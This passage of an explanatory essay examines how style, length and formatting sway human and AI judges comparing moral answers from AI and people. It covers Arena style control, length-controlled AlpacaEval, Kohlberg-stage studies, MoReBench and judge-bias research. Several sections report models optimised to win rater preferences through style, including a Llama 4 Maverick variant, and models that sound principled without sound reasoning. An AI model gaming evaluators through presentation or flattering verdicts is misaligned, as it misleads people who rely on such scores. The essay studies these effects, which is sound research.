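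The rankings also depended on which features were adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places after the adjustment for formatting but only six after the adjustment for both formatting and length. Llama 3.1 405B gained two places in this overall table from one adjustment and none from the combined one, although LMSYS wrote that it rose "substantially". It did rise from fourth to third on the harder questions.

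### Style control in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested whether emojis and tone also affected votes. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. That figure isn't adjusted for other differences, such as length or which models tended to write cheerfully. In the regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Some models still changed rank, so the first four features hadn't captured everything readers liked about style.

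Arena now routinely publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the rankings, lists the style-controlled version as the default for text in October 2026. Scale AI, which supplies training data, also includes style control in the ranking method described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

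The same adjustment doesn't suit every kind of question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 Arena made unadjusted scores the default for its search ranking. Moral questions could differ from ordinary chat in the same way, so researchers shouldn't apply Arena's length coefficient to moral answers.

The extra terms can also account for things other than style. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for a new kind of vote, cast partway through a conversation. One corrected for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model had when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

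### Adjusting an AI judge for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of language models that uses a version of GPT-4, instead of human voters, to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the test's results to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

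Dubois and colleagues fit a formula with terms for the model, the difference in length between responses and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. They estimate a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena uses one for all models. They also assume that extra length has diminishing returns.

The unadjusted test was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may still have lost more often because they left out something useful.

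The adjustment also brought the AI judge's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its rankings still reflected people's preference for long answers. The adjusted test therefore predicted people's choices better, but the higher correlation doesn't show that it measured substance.

### An invented moral example

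Suppose 70% of readers prefer an AI's 300-word answer to a person's 150-word answer, and a regression on many other pairs of moral answers gave a length coefficient of 1.2 before any rescaling. Both figures are invented.

raw log-odds: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 0.85

length difference: (300 − 150) ÷ (300 + 150) ≈ 0.33

effect of length: 1.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.40

adjusted log-odds: 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45

Converting 0.45 back to a percentage gives about 61%, the share of readers the regression predicts would still choose the AI's answer if the two were equally long. The length coefficient has to be estimated from other pairs, because with a single result of 70%, any share of the preference could be due to length.

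The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. The average lengths, 405 characters for GPT-4 and 324 for the students, give a proportional difference of 0.11, and GPT-4's lead of about 57 to 43 is 0.28 in log-odds. For length alone to explain that lead, the coefficient would have to be about 2.5. Readers would then choose an answer twice as long as an otherwise equal one about 70% of the time, which would be a strong preference but not an impossible one.

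### Why models write in the way raters like

Most models go through a second round of training, called preference training, which relies on choices much like Arena's votes. These choices don't record the rater's reasons, so if raters slightly prefer longer answers, training will tend to make answers longer.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It was among the models that fell when Arena adjusted for style and tone, so part of its appeal probably came from those features.

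Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether preference training also explains why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, only one of which had been through preference training, and asked them to continue. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 125 times compared with 4. It had also learned to follow instructions, among other differences, so this comparison can't show that preference training caused the overuse.

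Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text that contains words AI favours. They had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords and excluded those with the best-known AI words, including "delve". From the rest, they selected 30 pairs of nearly equal length in which one abstract had many more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In the 4,039 ratings left after they removed careless participants, the abstract with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the time.

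Juzek and Ward argue that such a slight preference can have a large effect when training draws on very many choices. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than they suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although about 213 people each rated up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. Another of their analyses allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. The very low p-value they report for this analysis comes from a test of whether the share is above zero, not above 50%.

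The two abstracts in each pair could also differ in content, since Llama wrote them separately. And the preference seemed to reverse when the wordier-sounding abstract contained "nuanced". In those pairs it won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. A style that at first helps an answer could therefore count against it once readers associate that style with AI.

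Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They cite Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* as evidence that evaluators put style before content. In that study, people and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers. If readers of moral advice skim in the same way, they will tend to reward the stylistic habits that the models learned in training.

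### Style that stays and reasons that disappear

For moral answers by an AI and by people, the difference in model scores becomes a single source effect:

log-odds of preferring the AI's answer = source effect + sum of (style coefficient × style difference)

The source effect includes every unmeasured difference in style as well as any advantage in the AI's reasons. Adjusting for Arena's counts of headings, bold text and lists would not change the comparison of the robbery answers, which are plain paragraphs. Adjusting for length would leave the difference between the student's "hurt" and GPT-4's "violation" in the source effect, and a readability score could capture only some of that difference.

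Adjustment can also remove the effect of substance. Suppose readers care only about the number of reasons, and each additional reason raises the log-odds of choosing an answer by 0.4. The AI always gives two more reasons than the person, so 69% of readers choose its answer. If every reason takes 20 words, the AI's answer is also 40 words longer. A regression that includes length but not reasons could attribute the whole preference to length and give an adjusted figure of 50%.

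Adding the number of reasons as another term in the model would help only if some long answers had few reasons and some short ones had many. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality can be hard to separate for ordinary questions too, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

Dubois and colleagues show that adjusting for length can inflate a win rate. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%. A simple length adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because the formula attributed the bad results to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient as a safeguard reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

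Tone raises a similar difficulty. LMArena's classifier had to label "mildly critical" answers as negative. If someone asks whether they wronged a friend, the criticism may be the verdict. Adjusting for tone would then remove part of the answer's moral content, which could make the comparison unfair if one source criticised people more often than the other.

### Too few pairs and too little overlap

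A regression needs many pairs with different combinations of style. With only ten pairs, a model with a source effect and nine style coefficients could usually fit the ten average results exactly, even if none of the nine features mattered. With four style terms, the regression would still have to estimate five numbers from ten results.

The AI and human answers also need to overlap in length and style. The source effect is the predicted preference when both answers have the same measured style. If the AI's answer is longer in every pair, the data include no such case, and the prediction depends on the shape assumed for the formula.

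For example, suppose the AI's answers are always between two and three times as long as the human ones, and 70% of readers choose them throughout that range. A formula in which each increase in the length difference has the same effect would give length a coefficient of zero and attribute the whole preference to the source. But length could explain the entire preference and produce the same data if readers favor longer answers only up to twice the length of the other answer, and extra length beyond that has no effect.

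This is less of a problem for Arena because it compares many models, and the relative lengths of their answers vary from one question to the next. Human and AI moral answers can differ more consistently in length. The two sets of answers overlapped in length in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, but a few unusual pairs would largely determine the adjusted result.

Dubois and colleagues also tested a simpler method that shows this weakness. It calculates a model's win rate separately for pairs where its answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two rates. If an AI's moral answer were shorter in only one of ten pairs, that pair would count for half the result.

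### What adjustment can add

Adjustment has a clear advantage over rewriting because it works on the answers people actually gave, so no reason can get lost. It also works on existing votes. LMArena's ranking code, including its extension for style control, is freely available in *Arena-Rank*, so reanalysing a published set of comparisons would take very little work.

Longer answers can contain more reasons as well as more padding, so either could be the cause if the AI's lead disappears after adjustment for length. But if the lead survives in a large set of answers, with plenty of overlap in length between AI and human ones, length is unlikely to be the main explanation. GPT-4's lead over advice columnists survived when Howe and colleagues matched the answers for length.

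Researchers could also use a regression to decide which features are worth testing in an experiment. If sentence length has no visible connection with preferences across several hundred moral answers but formal vocabulary does, rewriting the vocabulary would be the better first test. LMSYS described its adjustment as a first step and planned to follow it with randomised trials of length and formatting.

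## Scoring moral reasoning without reader preferences

If readers prefer AI answers because the reasons are better, people who assess only the reasons should also score the AI answers higher. If these assessors find the reasons no better, readers are probably responding to something else, such as style or a verdict that flatters them. Higher scores would be weaker evidence that the reasons explain the preference, because AI answers could contain better reasons that most readers never noticed.

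The difficulty is keeping an answer's prose from affecting its score. Researchers have tried asking judges narrower questions, classifying answers by type of reasoning, and checking answers against points that experts listed in advance.

### Five moral skills

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five skills: noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why they matter, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognising what else one needs to know. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all six.

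Their first experiment used 12 short cases from published collections. The models and 22 people recruited online listed up to five relevant features of each case, divided 100 points among those features by importance, and answered questions on the other skills. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case and each model's first answer. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and said which did better on each skill.

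Six models and five skills gave 30 comparisons with the human answers. A model was reliably ahead in 13 of them, and the human answers in none. GPT-4o led on four skills. The models did least well at connecting reasons to features and at reaching clear conclusions, with only one model reliably ahead on each.

These scores still depend on readers' impressions, because ordinary readers gave them. A narrow question may help readers look past the prose, but those who admire an answer may still rate it higher on all five skills. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the judges. The judges also agreed only modestly. On average, 72% chose the majority answer, but about 64% would do so if eight judges chose at random.

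### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

One of the published cases concerns Emma, a technology reviewer who finds a company's product "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must decide whether to criticise it publicly, "potentially damaging the company's reputation", or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. The description already mentions the harm, the reputation and the relationship, so a model can score well by repeating them. Its training data may also have included such cases.

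Kilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The longer preprint, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), prints them all. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It has rained recently, and he can hear a train. Boxes cover the floors, and three thin children in threadbare clothes try to hug him. He tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him to keep it to himself. To answer well, one has to realise that the children may need help and that the cat is a minor matter.

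The table converts the published coefficients for noticing relevant features into the share of judges who would choose the model's answer over the ordinary person's.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
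| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features. No model differed reliably from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, so the models' main weakness on the new cases was in noticing what was important.

This reversal is evidence that the judges were not responding only to style. The models received the same instructions in both experiments and presumably wrote in much the same way. If style alone explained why they won the first comparison, it should have helped them in the second too.

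However, the second experiment used new cases rather than adding irrelevant details to the original ones. The new cases may have been harder in other ways, or the people who answered them may have written better. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. Giving models the same case with and without the irrelevant details would better isolate their effect.

The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, and the judges rated these no better than ordinary people's answers on any skill. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday cases, or they may have one that untrained judges can't see. The selection also slightly favoured ordinary people, because the researchers chose from about five ordinary people's answers to each case and only three philosophers' answers.

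### Thirteen models and Kohlberg's stages

Researchers can classify the kind of reason an answer gives instead of asking which answer is better. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed six stages of moral development, which *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) groups into three levels. The early stages are about punishment and self-interest, the middle ones about social expectations and law, and the last two about principles that can justify or override a law.

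Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns Heinz, who cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife and considers stealing it. Kasat and colleagues gave 13 language models this dilemma and five others, including a trolley problem and a broken promise, then used language models to classify more than 600 answers by stage. The reasons in the table are illustrative, and the human figures are approximate ones the researchers used for comparison.

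| Stage | A typical reason about Heinz | Models | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He would go to prison | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | He needs his wife | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | A good husband would steal it | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Society depends on people obeying the law | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Her right to live outweighs the owner's property rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Every human life has a worth beyond any price | 31% | 5% |

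The models answered at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of cases. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no reliable difference.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing the reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls a similar worry the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

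Kasat and colleagues offer two main kinds of evidence besides the high stages. The models reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, whereas people tend to vary. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage, which the researchers call moral decoupling. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. In most models, reasons and choices broadly matched.

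### Whether the language and the reasoning come apart

Moral decoupling, where an answer's reasons don't support its choice, is potentially the strongest evidence because it is a fault in content, however well the answer reads. However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend opposite choices with reasons from the same stage. Kasat and colleagues coded choices as following or breaking a rule and expected high-stage reasoning to go with breaking it. But a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's right to decide is following a rule for a high-stage reason. A better method would be to read each answer and check whether its reasons support its choice.

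The consistency across dilemmas is also less damaging than it seems. Kasat and colleagues call the responses "logically indistinguishable", but two answers can be scored at the same stage and give quite different reasons. In their results, the models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and nearly always followed it in the doctor's dilemma, so they were responding to differences between the cases. The paper's text also contradicts one of its charts, reporting high consistency for every model where the chart shows notably low consistency for DeepSeek V3.1.

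The comparison with adults is weak because no human answers to the same dilemmas were classified by the same method. One of the sources for the human baseline is the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages.

The classification may reward style. GPT-4's "right to safety and personal autonomy" sounds like stage 5, while the student's "hurt an innocent man" could easily receive a lower stage even if both make the same objection. Three judge models gave similar average stages (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but they could still have disagreed about individual answers. Kasat and colleagues did not check the stages against human coders. They acknowledge that the judges may respond to high-sounding language, and that training rewards the same principles that define the highest stages.

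They cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model, as a partial check on this circularity, saying it had less training in moral language and scored lower. But it averages 5.33 in their table, higher than both GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general model of similar size.

Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's stages. Carol Gilligan objected that the stages undervalue reasoning about care and relationships. In her view, an answer about what Heinz owes his wife could be as mature as one about the right to life.

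The results are good evidence that models habitually use the language of rights and principles, but much weaker evidence that their reasons are bad. People may need years to reach stage 5, but a model could learn a sound stage 5 argument from existing texts without passing through the earlier stages.

### Criteria that experts write in advance

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can reward particular reasons without ranking whole styles of thought. *MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A criterion might require an answer to identify someone the decision would affect, or to explain why one duty outweighs another. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point, and another expert reviewed each rubric. A language model then checked each answer against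 the criteria.

The researchers checked whether the criteria favoured particular verdicts. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no reliable difference. This check is useful because a high score might otherwise only show that an answer reached the scorer's preferred verdict.

*MoReBench* also offers some evidence that popularity and moral reasoning differ, because models' scores on it had no clear relationship with their scores on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. But with only 14 models tested, a correlation below about 0.53 would not be statistically significant. *MoReBench* also scored the reasoning that models wrote before answering, which Arena's voters don't judge, and most Arena votes have nothing to do with morality.

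*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the test underestimates models because many of its criteria are too specific. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of criteria, one written by an expert and one by a model, that made the same or nearly the same moral point. The same answers met 81.4% of the experts' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. The experts' versions often added a demand, such as doing something "honestly".

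They then had models rewrite the 44% of expert criteria that seemed too specific. The average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, so much of the original shortfall depended on how the experts had worded their criteria. But the rewriting may also have removed important distinctions. "Considers the children" is easier to satisfy than "recognises that the children may be neglected", and only the second shows that someone understood Ethan's visit. Models also did the matching and scoring, so their shared tendencies could have affected every step.

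In another test, Zhu and Lazar had models write lists of criteria themselves. The lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of what the experts' lists contained. Much smaller models covered 81–86%, so either this skill is common even in weak models or a long list makes it easy to earn credit. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound argument.

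They also point out that without human answers to the same task, an AI's score of 60% could be better or worse than a person's. Scoring human and AI answers with the same criteria would make the wording less of a problem, provided the extra demands affected both equally.

### Judges who respond to style

Model judges can score thousands of answers cheaply, but presentation affects their scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues argued that such judges give style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik measured the problem in five later or comparable models. He gave them 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. In other pairs, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but no better.

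Each number below is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. An unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73–97% of the time. This sample is too small to show whether people have a slight preference or none. The formatting pairs weren't moral answers, and the robbery answers had no formatting. But the results show that formatting alone can change a model's score.

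Human judges have their own biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. Expertise can change which writing judges prefer without making them neutral. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), when the models worked from instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human prose to AI prose, while college-educated general readers preferred the AI's writing. Both groups were judging literature, where style should count. An ethicist who dislikes the style of AI prose could wrongly mark down a sound argument because of it.

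Authorship labels can also sway judges. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that labelling a text as written by a human or an AI affected model judges more than human ones. Assuming choices centred on an even split, the published effects imply that a human label raised a text's share of choices from about 43% to 57% among people and from 33% to 67% among models. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so asking a judge to justify its score is a poor way to detect this bias.

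### Separating the reasons from the prose

Researchers can reduce these biases by scoring plain lists of reasons, like those in a crossed design, instead of the full answers. The scorers would not know who wrote the original answers.

Style can still affect the people who make the lists. Researchers can test for this by including the same answer in two styles. If the formal version produces a longer list or a higher score, the procedure has not removed the effect of style. Researchers can also ask the scorers to guess each list's source, since accurate guesses would mean that the lists still contain clues to their source.

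Researchers should also report how far independent coders agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa measures this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each marked a criterion as met in 90% of answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so actual agreement of 86% would give a kappa of only 0.22. In *MoReBench*, two experts judging whether answers met its criteria reached a kappa of 0.75, which is good agreement.

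The model judge did less well, scoring 76.3 out of 100 in its worst category on F1, which combines missed points and false credit. If the two experts gave credit about equally often, their kappa of 0.75 corresponds to an F1 of about 87.5. The judge's extra errors would be especially harmful if it missed points in a student's informal prose that it credited in GPT-4's.

Writing the criteria before seeing any answers prevents researchers from choosing points that favour one side, but the experts may overlook good reasons that appear only in the answers. Zhu and Lazar compared experts' lists of criteria with models' lists. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 criteria found only in the models' lists and 2,542 found only in the experts'.

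Many of the additional criteria concerned presentation or method, such as balanced framing of a dilemma or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. For consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unique criteria than the models (917 to 878). Researchers could therefore add overlooked reasons after reading the answers, but blinded experts should approve the additions, and researchers should report scores with and without them.

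*MoReBench* also adjusts for length, dividing a model's average score by the average length of its responses. This discourages padding, but a model that gives twice as many good reasons in twice as many words scores no higher. Scoring extracted reasons avoids this penalty because extraction removes the padding first.

### Which reasons deserve credit

Even if a scoring procedure removed style completely, someone would still have to decide which reasons are good. *MoReBench* partly avoids this by including 150 scenarios with separate criteria for five ethical theories. The models averaged 65.9% when asked to reason as Kantians, who stress duties and respect for persons, and 64.8% as utilitarians, who aim for the best overall consequences. They averaged 58.0% on virtue ethics, which focuses on character. These scores can show how well a model applies a theory, but not whether the theory is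 right.

The choice of theory could decide the comparison between the robbery answers. Suppose blind coders use five criteria and agree about which ones each answer meets:

| Criterion | Student | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to what the robber did to the victim | Yes | Yes |
| Says that he overrode the victim's choices | No | Yes |
| Considers the wider harm of the drug money | No | Yes |
| Criticises his motive | Yes | No |
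| Answers the excuse that nobody was shot | Yes | No |

If each criterion is worth one point, both answers score 3. GPT-4 wins 5 to 3 if respect for choice is worth three points, and the student wins 5 to 3 if motive is worth three instead. The coders could agree about what each answer contains and still disagree about how to weight the criteria.
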